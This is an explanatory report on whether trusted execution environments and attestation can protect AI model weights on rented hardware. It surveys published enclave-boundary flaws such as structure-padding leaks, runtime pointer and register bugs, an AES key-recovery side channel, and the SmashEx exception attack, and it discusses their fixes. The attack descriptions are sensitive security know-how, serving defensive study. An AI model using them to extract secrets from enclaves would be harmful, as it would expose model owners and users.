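# Data leaks at enclave boundaries and whether attested hardware can protect AI model weights

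## Enclaves, attestation and what they promise

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor or machine whose code and memory the hardware shields from all other software, including the operating system. AI developers have begun to design systems that run models inside TEEs on other people's computers, so that nobody there can copy the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The hardware can stop the rest of the machine from reading protected memory, but it does not check whether the protected program sends out the right bytes, so the weights' safety also depends on that program.

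Any useful program in a TEE has to send data out, such as a model's answers and requests to the disk and network. The software inside the TEE writes these messages. *A Tale of Two Worlds* (Van Bulck, Oswald and colleagues, 2019), a security study of the libraries that guard this boundary, describes the hardware's contribution as a fairly coarse form of memory isolation, which leaves the developer to keep the software secure. The same doubt about the software's security applies to proposals to use TEEs to check what AI chips are running, because a program inside the TEE produces the answer there too.

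### Why the weights have to be in the clear

Encrypting stored data and network traffic is routine, but data is harder to protect while a processor is using it. Running a trained model on a new input, called inference, means multiplying the input by the weights through many layers, and the processor needs the actual values to do the arithmetic. Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, therefore treat full decryption as a requirement in their design paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Homomorphic encryption, a family of techniques for computing on data without decrypting it, might avoid this requirement, but they judged in June 2025 that it could not yet deliver the scale and speed that AI inference needs. It also cannot by itself show that the machine carried out the correct operations, as the Confidential Computing Consortium, an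 industry body, points out in its reference paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022).

The weights are exposed for as long as the service runs. When the service starts, its software copies them into the memory of a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computation. They stay there unchanged, and the GPU reads them again on every pass through the model. Jain, Go and Mahajan note in *CloakLM* (2026) that a single deployment may answer millions of requests from the same copy, so a thief who sees only part of the weights can come back for the rest.

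The operator of an ordinary server can read prompts, generated text and weights, because they sit in plaintext in the machine's main memory and travel in plaintext between its chips (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Sources disagree about how far a TEE changes this inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write that the confidential mode on GPUs from NVIDIA, the leading maker, keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues write that the mode controls who may read that memory but leaves the contents in plaintext, because decrypting on every read would slow the GPU too much. It seems safer to assume plaintext, because Jain and colleagues give the more specific account, and Asad and Grunseid were measuring speed and took the security guarantee as given.

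A typical deployment involves three parties. The model owner, who trained or adapted the model, wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The data owner sends prompts and wants to keep them and the answers secret. The service provider runs the machines and wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it cannot see what they put there. Jain and colleagues explain that model owners accept this arrangement because demand for inference pushes AI companies to rent GPUs from cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A company that rents keeps control of its software but gives up physical control of the hardware. If the weights leak, a competitor can serve the model at almost no extra cost.

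One organisation can hold two of these roles. When a developer installs its model in a customer's own data centre, the customer is both data owner and service provider. The developer then wants to keep the weights from the party with the best access to the machine.

### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Confidential computing is the industry's name for protecting data in use with a TEE. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as providing "a level of assurance" that outsiders cannot view or alter the data inside it, or alter its code. This is rightly weaker than a guarantee. The host is everything on the machine outside the TEE: the operating system, the other programs, the devices, and the hypervisor, which is the software that creates and manages virtual machines.

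An enclave, one of the two main TEE designs, holds part of one program. The best-known example is Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions). In its SGX developer guide, Intel tells programmers to identify a program's secrets, put them in the enclave with the code that works on them, and leave the rest outside. Intel also advises keeping the enclave small, because less code usually means fewer defects.

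An SGX enclave sits within the memory range of the ordinary program around it. The processor stops outside code from reading the enclave, but code inside the enclave can read and write the outside memory. Van Bulck and colleagues explain that, to transfer large inputs and outputs, one side passes a pointer (a memory address) and the enclave copies data from or to that address. This is fast, but it relies entirely on the enclave's code to copy the right data. An enclave cannot avoid exchanging data with the outside, because it has no direct access to the operating system's services. To write a file, it has to call a function on the host, and Intel acknowledges in its guide that dealing with the operating system "requires the release of data".

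A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that holds an entire virtual machine, including its operating system and applications. AMD's version is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A small security processor on the chip generates an encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, which encrypts data on its way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. The hypervisor never receives the key. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers.

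Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from swapping one encrypted page of memory for another, or from restoring an old one. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a table of which page belongs where and checks it on memory accesses. TDX offers broadly similar guarantees. Intel describes TDX as built for whole virtual machines in the cloud and SGX as built for individual applications.

Choosing between the designs mostly means weighing convenience against the amount of code that has to be correct. According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, the small trusted part of an SGX program is easier to review, but splitting an existing application in two is laborious. Many developers instead load the entire application into the enclave with a compatibility layer, which loses the advantage of a small trusted part. Enclaves also lack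 GPU support. A confidential virtual machine runs existing software without source code changes, and vendors have extended the protection to GPUs, so it is the natural choice for large AI models. However, it places a full operating system inside the boundary.

Moving to a confidential virtual machine does not remove the boundary problem either, because the virtual machine still uses disks and networks that the host controls. Memory encryption covers only data in protected memory. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead say that data leaving that memory depends on ordinary software encryption, such as the TLS protocol that secures web traffic. If the software encrypts the wrong buffer, or forgets to encrypt one, the chip will not prevent the leak.

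Lost speed used to be a good reason to forgo these protections, but it is becoming a weaker one. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, ran models on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs with the protection on and off. With it on, well-configured inference lost about 1–3% of its throughput, inference with unmodified serving software lost 30–40%, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. Jain and colleagues, citing other work, put the added delay at 10–20% and say that most inference still runs without this protection.

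### How attestation works

A model owner who rents a remote machine cannot see whether it is running a TEE or what is in that TEE. Attestation addresses this by giving the owner a hardware-signed statement of what the TEE has loaded.

Attestation begins with a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the TEE's starting code and settings. The host copies the starting contents into memory, and the hardware computes the hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the input changes. The host is untrusted, but if it loaded different code, the hash would be different. ANSSI warns that the measurement does not cover memory that software adds after startup. The usual solution is for the measured code to check the next piece of code before starting it, and for each piece to do the same for the one after it, up to the application.

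Next, the remote party sends a challenge, a value it has not used before. A trusted component on the chip signs a report containing the challenge, the measurement and details such as the firmware version. Because the signature covers the challenge, the host cannot pass off an old report as a new one. In SEV-SNP, the signing key derives from fuses that AMD sets during manufacture.

Someone then has to verify the report. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the general model of attestation from the internet's main standards body. It calls the party that checks the report the verifier and the party that acts on the outcome the relying party. One organisation may be both. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip's manufacturer, confirms that the challenge is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with its reference values,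 the hashes it already regards as good.

Attestation depends heavily on that list of good hashes, which the hardware does nothing to produce. A hash doesn't indicate whether the software behind it is good or bad, so somebody has to know what each one stands for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party inspect the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the source independently and compare the result with the published program.

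The last step is to decide whether to trust the attested system. Birkholz and colleagues define trust as a choice one makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system which can inform the choice. In one of their examples, a manufacturer wants to hide a machine-learning model from the customers who buy its devices, so its server sends the model, or the key that decrypts it, only after the device passes attestation. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) adds that attestation establishes only the properties in the signed evidence, and that a further check has to tie those properties to the endpoint that will receive the client's data. Without that check, a client could approve one machine and send its secrets to another.

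If every step succeeds, the relying party knows that a genuine chip loaded a particular program, but not that the program is safe. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the image contains a backdoor or an accidental flaw, the hardware will still report the image's hash accurately. Even a chip with perfect isolation would run a program that leaks and sign a correct measurement of it.

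### What the attacker can and cannot do

In the standard threat model, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE. For SEV-SNP, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead describe a hypervisor that can read and write any of the host's memory, choose which physical memory the virtual machine receives, inject interrupts, pause or copy the machine, and control every device presented to it. Intel's guide warns of further risks for an SGX enclave, because the host chooses which of the enclave's functions to call, in what order and with what inputs, and anyone can load the enclave, including an attacker using a program written to expose its flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker also controls the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. In their model, each of the three parties treats the other two as attackers.

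The customer still has to trust the chip maker's manufacturing, firmware and keys, as well as the program inside the TEE. No vendor promises availability, since whoever controls the power switch can always turn the machine off.

Protection is less clear for side channels, which are indirect traces of a computation, such as its timing or power use, that can reveal a secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives the example of a program that works through a secret cryptographic key bit by bit, doing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1. Anyone who can measure the program's power use closely enough can read off the key without touching protected memory. AMD has closed some side channels but treats them in general as outside SEV-SNP's threat model, and the Consortium divides responsibility for them among chip vendors, other suppliers and application developers.

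The sources disagree more sharply about physical attacks. The Consortium counts basic ones as in scope, including monitoring the wires between chips and plugging an attack device into a port. ANSSI reports that the hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues for including them. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead acknowledge that in the cloud, the company that runs the hypervisor usually also owns the building. Because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks, it oddly treats that company as untrusted with the software but trusted with the hardware.

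This matters a good deal for model weights. The Consortium says it aims to make attacks on a TEE uneconomic, but concedes that states may weigh the costs and benefits differently. ANSSI recommends confidential computing as an extra layer of defence but does not consider it secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted attack. It tells customers who distrust their provider to find another or use their own hardware. The research institute RAND, in a report that Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, strongly recommends confidential computing for models dangerous enough to need protection from state-backed thieves, with two conditions. The TEE must include protections against physical attack, which the vendors' threat model excludes. An audit, which no chip can perform, must also establish that the code inside the TEE does not leak the weights.

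### Four kinds of failure

Pattern Labs and Anthropic sort the dangers into systemic risks, which come with the components that everyone buys, and introduced risks, which a team creates in building its own system. That is a good guide to who has to fix a fault. For working out how a secret gets out, and what would have stopped it, a division into four is more useful:

- The program copies out too much: working just as its author wrote it, it sends the host data that the author never meant to send, such as leftover memory in the unused padding bytes between the fields of a data structure.
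- The program is no longer its owner's: an attacker feeds it an input that triggers a bug and gains control of what it does inside the TEE.
- The hardware leaks: secrets escape through a side channel, or to someone with physical access to the machine, even though the program has no bug.
- Someone trusts the attestation for more than it proves: a relying party takes a valid signature as evidence that the program is safe, or that the report came from a real TEE when an attacker has in fact stolen a signing key.

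## How padding bytes carry enclave memory outside

An enclave can return a correct result and still leak part of a secret to the host. *Leaking Uninitialized Secure Enclave Memory via Structure Padding* (Lee and Kim, 2017) describes one way this happens. The unused bytes that a compiler leaves inside a data structure can hold old enclave memory, and Intel's development tools generate code that copies those bytes out of the enclave. The host can then read them without needing a bug that gives it control of the enclave.

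### Why a structure contains unused bytes

Intel's SGX tools are for programs written in C and C++. Programmers in these languages group related values, called fields, into a structure. Processors work best when the address of a value is a multiple of its size, so an eight-byte number should start at byte 0, 8, 16 and so on. Leadford (2019), in *Padding the struct*, an article for the security firm NCC Group, explains that reading a badly placed value can take several memory accesses and, on some ARM processors in certain configurations, raises an error. The compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, puts the fields at suitable addresses by inserting padding bytes between them, without changing their order.

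Lee and Kim's example has three fields, of 8, 1 and 8 bytes. They hold 17 bytes of data, but the structure occupies 24:

| Position in the structure | Contents | Set when the program assigns all three fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes 0–7 | First field | Yes |
| Byte 8 | Second field | Yes |
| Bytes 9–15 | Padding | No |
| Bytes 16–23 | Third field | Yes |

The third field must start at a multiple of 8, so the compiler skips bytes 9 to 15 and puts it at byte 16. Setting every field leaves these seven padding bytes untouched. Under the C standard, padding takes "unspecified values", but in practice the bytes usually keep whatever the program last stored at that place in memory.

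Padding bytes could hold almost anything the program has handled. Each running function keeps its working variables in an area of memory called the stack. When the function finishes, the program moves a pointer to mark the space as free but does not wipe it, and the next function stores its variables in the same space. Programs also take blocks of memory from a pool called the heap and return them after use. Intel warns in its SGX developer guide that a returned block may go to another part of the program with its old contents intact, and that those contents may then leak from the enclave.

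This does little harm inside a single program, because code that reads the leftover bytes could have read the original secret anyway. It becomes a leak when the program passes the structure to someone who isn't supposed to see that memory.

### From the enclave to the host

SGX developers usually use a tool to generate the code that carries data across the enclave boundary. They list the enclave's ECALLs (calls from the host into the enclave) and OCALLs (calls from the enclave out to the host) in a definition file, along with the type of each input and result. Edger8r, a tool in Intel's SGX software development kit (SDK), reads the file and generates the connecting functions for both sides. These functions exchange data through a marshalling structure, a block of host memory with a place for each input and result.

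Intel's reference manual for the SDK (2019) describes the checks that these functions make. For example, they confirm that a pointer supplied by the host points outside the enclave, so that the host cannot trick the enclave into overwriting its own memory. Van Bulck and colleagues later found that Edger8r did not remove every flaw in the handling of pointers and registers. Even perfect checks of this kind would not stop a padding leak, because they test where the data is going and how much of it there is, but not whether the program ever set each byte.

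Lee and Kim's ECALL example is a function that takes encrypted input and returns the 24-byte structure. The data moves as follows:

1. The function borrows a block of heap memory and decrypts the input into it.
2. It works on the decrypted input, then gives the block back without wiping it.
3. It borrows memory for the result structure, which may be the same memory that held the decrypted input a moment earlier.
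4. It sets the three fields and returns the structure.
5. The generated code copies the whole structure into the marshalling structure, in host memory.

The host then has the 17 bytes the developer meant to return and seven more that may be part of the decrypted input, which the sender had encrypted so that the host could not read it.

In the OCALL example, the enclave passes the same kind of structure to a function on the host, along with an ordinary number. The generated code inside the enclave reserves space in host memory, copies the structure there in one step, copies the number, and makes the call. Lee and Kim's host function then prints every byte of the structure, including the padding. An OCALL can be the more dangerous of the two because the enclave makes it partway through a task, when secrets it is using may still be in memory.

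Elsewhere in its guide, Intel tells developers that an OCALL exposes only the function's arguments and return value. This is true because the padding is part of the argument, but a developer could easily take it to mean that only the fields leave the enclave.

Edger8r's output copies the padding because it moves the structure with a single C assignment, which treats the structure as one block. This is a natural way to write a code generator, since one line copies every field correctly however many there are. Copying the fields separately would also require a list of them. Developers can import types from ordinary C header files, but Intel notes that Edger8r cannot analyse their definitions, so it probably has no list of fields for those types. Intel does not give this as its reason for using a single assignment.

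Reading the generated code is not enough to prove the leak, because under the C standard, assigning one structure to another may or may not copy the padding. SEI (the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University) points this out in its CERT C rules for secure programming. Lee and Kim ran small examples written for the purpose, using version 1.9 of the SGX SDK for Linux on a machine with an Intel Core i7-6700K desktop processor, and confirmed the leak in both cases. They did not report extracting a key from a real application, or how many existing enclaves passed padded structures to the host.

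### How serious the leak is

Lee and Kim expected the impact to be similar to that of Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library disclosed in 2014. Heartbleed let anyone on the internet ask a vulnerable server for a short reply and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory as well, sometimes including private keys. The comparison is fair about the kind of data at risk, because enclaves keep their secrets in plaintext and any leaked byte could belong to a key or a password.

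The comparison with Heartbleed overstates how much memory leaks. A single Heartbleed reply could carry more than nine thousand times as much memory as the seven bytes of padding in Lee and Kim's structure. The attacker also cannot choose which memory to read, since the compiler fixes the position of the padding and the program's earlier activity determines its contents.

The host controls the ECALLs, so it can partly make up for this by collecting padding from many of them. Leadford shows the effect with a small network server that sends its clients a padded structure. Each reply contained three bytes of the server's stack, and three requests returned three different sets of bytes. A program also leaks more at once when it sends many structures together. An array of 100 structures like Lee and Kim's would contain 700 bytes of padding.

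For a system that protects AI model weights, the main danger would be to the encryption key, because a thief with the key and the encrypted weights file would not need to leak the weights themselves. A typical 32-byte key would fit in the padding of five structures, if each one happened to capture a different part of it. Copying 100 gigabytes of weights seven bytes at a time would take more than 14 billion structures. This is an inference from the sizes alone, since Lee and Kim did not test such a system.

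Operating systems had the same problem well before Lee and Kim found it in SGX. The kernel, the core of an operating system, answers requests from ordinary programs by filling in structures and copying them to the program's memory. SEI lists three vulnerabilities catalogued in 2010 that let programs read leftover kernel memory this way. One was in KVM, the virtualisation system in Linux, which failed to clear the padding and reserved fields of some structures. Another was in the Linux code that controls network traffic. In the third, a system call returned a structure with several ordinary fields that the kernel had never set, so uninitialised memory can leak through ordinary fields as well as through padding, where it is harder to notice. In all three cases the operating system held the secrets and programs were the outsiders, whereas in SGX the enclave holds the secrets and the operating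 system is the outsider.

SEI rates the severity of its rule on padded structures as "low" and the likelihood as "unlikely". Those ratings cover C programs in general and seem too mild for enclaves, which hold a program's secrets and run on a hostile host.

### What Intel changed

Lee and Kim reported the problem to Intel on 23 June 2017. After a long exchange, the SDK's developers told them that the documentation would carry an explicit warning. Intel's developer guide still had the warning at the end of its October 2023 edition, explaining that the generated routines copy the entire structure and can expose stack or heap data to the host.

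Intel recommends that developers use the standard C function memset to fill every structure with zeros before it crosses the boundary. Clearing secrets as soon as the program has finished with them would also help, but Intel acknowledges that the enclave may make an OCALL while a secret is still in use, and that developers may not be able to ensure that other people's libraries clear secrets from memory. The compiler may also remove the code that clears a secret if the program never reads that memory again. Intel therefore tells developers to clear secrets with memset_s, which the compiler must leave in place.

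The SDK does not appear to have changed how it handles padding. Intel (2026) still lists Edger8r among the tools in version 2.29, released on 30 April 2026. The release notes go back to version 1.5 and do not mention padding, although many entries list only unspecified bug fixes. They record two changes to Edger8r by name. Version 2.5 added a feature called structure deep copy, and version 2.17.1 made the generated code work around a processor vulnerability.

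The name "deep copy" is misleading here because Lee and Kim had used it for their proposed fix for padding, which copies a structure field by field, while Intel uses it to mean following pointers. In a support article, Intel gives the example of a table that contains a pointer to a list of pairs. An ordinary copy includes only the address of the list, while a deep copy also includes the pairs. Following pointers does nothing about padding. Intel's manual also rules out deep copy for structures passed by value, where the program passes the structure itself instead of a pointer to it. Both of Lee and Kim's cases pass structures this way.

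A developer can avoid much of the ECALL problem by returning the result through a host-supplied pointer marked as output only. The generated code then creates a zero-filled buffer inside the enclave and copies it out after the enclave's function has written its result there. A function that sets the fields one at a time will normally leave zeros in the padding, but one that builds the structure elsewhere and then assigns it to the buffer as a whole could still copy old bytes into the padding. OCALLs have no equivalent protection, because the generated code copies the enclave's data out unchanged.

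Intel puts the final responsibility on the developer, who "should review the code that the Edger8r tool generates". The advice is sound, but it partly defeats the purpose of a tool meant to spare developers from writing boundary code by hand.

### Four ways to stop it

Lee and Kim suggest changing Edger8r to copy the three fields separately and skip the padding. This would make the generated code more complicated, especially for nested structures, because Edger8r would have to go through every level of nesting.

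Even this may leak data if the destination is another padded structure. The C standard allows padding to take unspecified values whenever a program writes to a field, so each write could put stray bytes next to the field. SEI's preferred method avoids this by writing the fields end to end into a plain block of bytes and sending only that block. With Lee and Kim's structure, 17 bytes would leave the enclave. The host code would then have to unpack them, so both sides of the interface need to change.

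**Packing.** The programmer can tell the compiler to leave no gaps, which shrinks the structure to 17 bytes and puts the third field at byte 9. Lee and Kim note that the misaligned data slows the program, though Leadford says modern processors are less sensitive to this than older ones. SEI adds that padding can return if the programmer requests a particular alignment for one of the fields.

SEI also describes a variant that keeps the alignment. The programmer declares the padding bytes as named fields, sets them to zero, and adds a check that stops the build if the compiler has inserted any other gaps. The number of padding bytes depends on the compiler and the processor, so the programmer has to recalculate it for each new platform.

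**Zeroing**, which Intel recommends, is the easiest fix to apply to existing code. Lee and Kim say it can prevent any leak of this kind but slows the code somewhat. SEI disagrees, and gives zeroing followed by ordinary assignments as an example of code that breaks its rule.

SEI objects that the compiled code may overwrite the zeroed padding with old data. To store a small value, a processor first puts it in a register, a slot inside the processor that holds a few bytes. The code may set only the lowest byte of the register, leave old data in the rest, and then write the whole register over the field and its padding. This can happen in Lee and Kim's structure because the one-byte field and its seven bytes of padding together fill the eight bytes of a full register. The C standard permits the wider write, since a correct program never relies on what the padding contains.

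SEI does not name a compiler that does this, but Leadford found a case where some versions of GCC between 4.7 and 8.0 leave padding uninitialised when a programmer would expect zeros. An empty list of starting values normally makes GCC set a whole structure to zero, including the padding. These versions skipped the padding if the program later set the fields and copied the entire structure to another buffer. Zeroing is still worth doing because it will stop the leak in most builds, but a developer protecting something valuable should also check the compiled program. Leadford recommends Valgrind, a testing tool that can detect when a program sends out memory it never set.

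Lee and Kim consider **selective initialization** the most practical solution. An automated tool finds which of a program's uninitialized memory could reach an outsider and clears only that, which should slow the program less than clearing everything. They point to two existing tools, SafeInit and UniSan, the latter built for operating-system kernels, and said they would look for the technique best suited to SGX. This approach depends on the tool's analysis. If the tool misses a leak, the leak remains and the developer gets no warning.

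The Linux kernel has tried something similar with STRUCTLEAK, a GCC plugin that finds uninitialized structures and sets them to zero. It relies on the same mechanism as the empty list, so the fault that Leadford found in GCC could also make it fail. Leadford looked through kernel code that followed the risky pattern and found nothing an attacker could use, but left open whether such a case exists.

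### What a padding leak needs

A padding leak requires three conditions: the data type has padding, the memory it reuses previously held a secret, and the program copies the whole structure outside the enclave. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. Packing the structure removes the padding, wiping secrets after use removes the old data, and sending only the fields keeps the leftover bytes inside.

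The padding is hard to see in a code review. Lee and Kim's source code has three fields and three assignments, with nothing to indicate seven extra bytes. Inspecting the source code behind a measurement therefore gives a model owner or customer weaker assurance, unless the reviewers also check how the compiler lays out the data. SEI lists several automated tools that flag padded structures when a program passes them across a trust boundary.

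Testing can miss a secret left in the padding, because whether it is there depends on what the enclave did beforehand. A function that returned seven zero bytes of padding in the developer's tests might return seven bytes of a key in service, after a different sequence of calls. An attacker on the host can keep trying sequences that the developer never tested.

The interface copies data to an outside reader by design, and this is not unique to SGX. The same leak should be possible when a confidential virtual machine sends padded structures to a disk or GPU through host-readable memory, although this is an inference, since Lee and Kim tested only SGX enclaves.

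## Other leaks in the code that crosses the enclave boundary

Padding leaks are one of ten kinds of boundary flaw that Van Bulck and colleagues catalogued in their 2019 study of shielding runtimes, the libraries inside an enclave that clean and check what enters and leaves. They read the source code of eight runtimes by hand and found 35 vulnerabilities, including new ones in every runtime. The findings led to five records in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws.

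Four of the eight runtimes came from companies: Intel's SGX SDK, Microsoft's Open Enclave, Google's Asylo (which builds on Intel's SDK), and the security company Fortanix's toolkit for writing enclaves in the Rust language. Graphene-SGX and SGX-LKL are library operating systems, which let an unmodified Linux program run inside an enclave. The other two, Keystone and Sancus, are research systems for other processors, so the problem is not limited to Intel's hardware.

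The study covered only open-source runtimes and assumed that the applications on top of them had no memory bugs, so its count of 35 is best treated as a minimum. In their 2020 talk *Ramming Enclave Gates*, Van Bulck and Alder reported a total of more than 40 vulnerabilities of 11 kinds, with seven CVE records. They also covered the settings of the processor's floating-point unit, which the 2019 study had not examined.

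### What a runtime has to clean

A runtime has two layers to look after. The lower one is the state of the processor itself. When the host calls an SGX enclave, the hardware switches to a fixed starting point in the enclave's code but leaves most registers and flags as the host set them. The upper layer consists of the arguments and results of each call. The ten duties divide between the layers as follows, with one runtime that failed at each:

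| Layer | What the runtime must do | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Processor state | Reset the status flags on entry | Intel SGX SDK |
| Processor state | Switch to the right private stack | Graphene-SGX |
| Processor state | Clear the registers on exit | SGX-LKL |
| Call arguments | Check that pointers from the host lead outside the enclave | Open Enclave |
| Call arguments | Handle text strings of unknown length safely | Intel SGX SDK |
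| Call arguments | Keep address calculations from overflowing | Fortanix's Rust toolkit |
| Call arguments | Reject buffers that lie partly inside the enclave | Asylo |
| Call arguments | Copy a pointer into the enclave before checking it, so that the host cannot swap it afterwards | Graphene-SGX |
| Call arguments | Check the values that the host returns from an OCALL | SGX-LKL |
| Call arguments | Clear the padding in outgoing structures | Intel SGX SDK |

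The flaw in how Intel's SDK handled flags shows how small these mistakes can be. Some instructions on Intel processors fill or copy a run of bytes, and a direction flag determines whether they work up through memory or down. Compilers assume that the flag is set to "up" whenever a function starts. Intel's runtime did not reset it, so the host could enter the enclave with the flag set to "down". The code that Edger8r generates to fill an output buffer with zeros would then wipe the memory in front of the buffer instead, and the buffer would be copied to the host with its old contents. The enclave crashed soon afterwards, but too late to stop the leak. Zeroing this buffer also helps an ECALL avoid leaking padding, so the wrong flag setting could undo that protection even though the source code looked correct.

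SGX-LKL did not clear the enclave's registers on exit. It saved them with a standard C function that leaves their contents in place, because an ordinary program does not need to hide them from the code that runs next. Van Bulck and colleagues ran a small program inside SGX-LKL that used AES, the most common encryption algorithm. After the enclave exited, they found that the registers still held the cipher's working state and its round keys, which AES derives from the main key.

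Graphene-SGX's entry code did not check whether a host that claimed to be returning from an OCALL was really doing so. The host could "return" to a thread that had never made an OCALL. That thread would then run with its stack pointer in the wrong place, and whatever was in memory there would determine which code ran next.

Pointers cause much of the trouble in the upper layer. The host cannot read a secret inside the enclave, but it can pass the secret's address to the enclave as if it were the address of ordinary input. Security researchers call a program misused this way a confused deputy. Graphene-SGX passed the list of command-line arguments from the host to the application without checking where the list pointed. When Van Bulck and colleagues ran a program that only prints its arguments, it printed secrets from enclave memory.

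A bad length can do the same damage even if the pointer is fine. Asylo's code rejected an input buffer that was entirely inside the enclave, but accepted one that started a byte before the enclave and extended into it. The code should have checked that the buffer was entirely outside. Asylo also turned off Edger8r's automatic checks for 14 arguments and did not adequately check several of them itself.

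Values that the host returns are easy to overlook because the enclave asked for them. Programs often write a long message in pieces, and after each piece the operating system reports how many bytes it accepted. SGX-LKL passed this number to the application unchecked. If the host overstated it, the application read past the end of its own buffer and sent out the memory after it. Researchers had known since 2013 that a hostile operating system could carry out such attacks, called Iago attacks, but the vulnerability was still common in the library operating systems six years later.

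Open Enclave had a similar bug in the function that obtains attestation reports. The function got the report's size from the host twice. It reserved memory using the first size but passed the second to the application, so a host that returned a larger second size could make the application read past the end of the report. Microsoft's sample attestation program could leak up to 10 kilobytes of enclave memory this way, far more than a padded structure would.

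Microsoft's SDK had another such leak in its socket calls, which programs use for network traffic. According to NVD's *CVE-2020-15224*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a malicious host application could read privileged data from the enclave's heap in every version before 0.12.0. OSV's *CVE-2020-15224* (2020) rates its severity 6.8 out of 10, or "medium". The score is lowered because the attacker needs an account on the machine, so it seems too mild for an enclave, as do SEI's ratings for padding.

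Van Bulck and colleagues also extended the work on padding, finding that it could leak from Open Enclave, whose code generator is a modified copy of Edger8r, and from Sancus and Keystone, which do not use SGX. They concluded that a runtime can handle padding for the developer only if its interface is fixed in advance. Graphene-SGX can pack every structure it sends because its own developers defined them all, but an SDK cannot, because each developer who uses it defines new structures.

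### Why generated code, deep copying and Rust fell short

By 2019 the industry had three ways to save developers from having to check the enclave boundary by hand, but Van Bulck and colleagues found flaws in all of them.

Intel generated the checks with Edger8r. The generated code rejected any text string that lay inside the enclave, but before checking the pointer, it measured the string's length by counting characters up to the zero byte that marks the end. The host could therefore pass an address inside the enclave and, even though the call was rejected, learn from the number of counting steps where the next zero byte was. By repeatedly interrupting an encryption and probing its saved state this way, the researchers recovered a complete AES key after an average of 881 encryptions.

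Intel fixed this by having the host work out the string's length. The enclave now checks the whole range at once, copies the string in and adds its own zero byte at the end. Microsoft then adopted the same fix in Open Enclave but left out the zero byte. This created a more dangerous vulnerability than the original side channel, because an application could now run past the end of a string and overwrite other enclave memory.

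Deep copying was Microsoft's own addition. Open Enclave copies the contents of every buffer into the marshalling structure and then into the enclave, so the application works on a private copy and never touches the host's pointer. The copying was reasonable, but the code around it had two flaws. When the generated code found that the host had supplied a bad address, it refused the call but then wrote an error code to that same address. Microsoft had also written eight built-in functions by hand, and one that helps with attestation never checked its pointer. The host could use either flaw to write a fixed value anywhere in the enclave. In a sample file-encryption program, the researchers used them to overwrite part of the AES key material.

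Rust is a programming language that rules out many memory errors at compile time. Fortanix used it to confine all host pointers to one type, which checks every address. This leaves much less code to get right, but the check contained an error. The check calculated the end of a buffer by adding the length to the starting address, and a large enough length made the sum wrap around to a small number. Rust can catch such overflows, but by default it does so only in debug builds.

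The Rust flaw was probably the least serious of these. Van Bulck and colleagues confirmed it by running the checking function in a separate test program, and did not use it to steal anything from an enclave. It also worked only if the enclave sat near the top of the address range, although the host can arrange that. Fortanix's toolkit did better than most in the study, partly because it hides a deliberately small interface from the developer. Putting the checks in one place is still worthwhile because one correction then repairs every application, but those shared checks have to be correct.

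The researchers also criticised how runtimes respond to an attack. Most rejected a call with a bad pointer but kept accepting new ones, so the host could repeat the string attack hundreds of times. An honest host has no reason to pass an address inside the enclave, so they recommend that the runtime destroy its secrets or stop permanently the first time this happens. In the longer term, they favour processors that attach permissions to pointers, so that outside code could not create a valid pointer into the enclave.

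### Interruptions at the wrong moment

A runtime that performs every check correctly can still fail if the host interrupts it halfway through. In 2021, Cui, Yu and colleagues showed in *SmashEx* how to exploit this through exceptions, the events that make a processor stop what it is doing, such as a timer running out or a division by zero.

The operating system normally handles exceptions and can pass them on to the program concerned. SGX kept this arrangement, even though the operating system is now the attacker. The hardware saves and clears the registers before control leaves the enclave, and ensures that the enclave later either resumes where it stopped or starts at its fixed entry point. But it cannot postpone an exception during a delicate operation in the enclave.

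Returning from an OCALL is one such delicate moment. The enclave comes back with registers that the host controls, and the runtime has to clean them and find its private stack again. The attack proceeds roughly like this:

1. The host returns from an OCALL with values of its choosing in the registers.
2. Before the runtime has finished cleaning up, the host causes an exception. The hardware saves the registers, including the host's values.
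3. The host re-enters the enclave and asks it to handle the exception.
4. The runtime's exception handler takes its stack location from the saved registers, which it wrongly treats as the enclave's own, and copies data there.

The host can then corrupt the enclave's stack, control what the enclave runs and read its memory. None of this requires a side channel or a bug in the application. Nearly all the runtimes place their code at predictable addresses, which helps the attacker.

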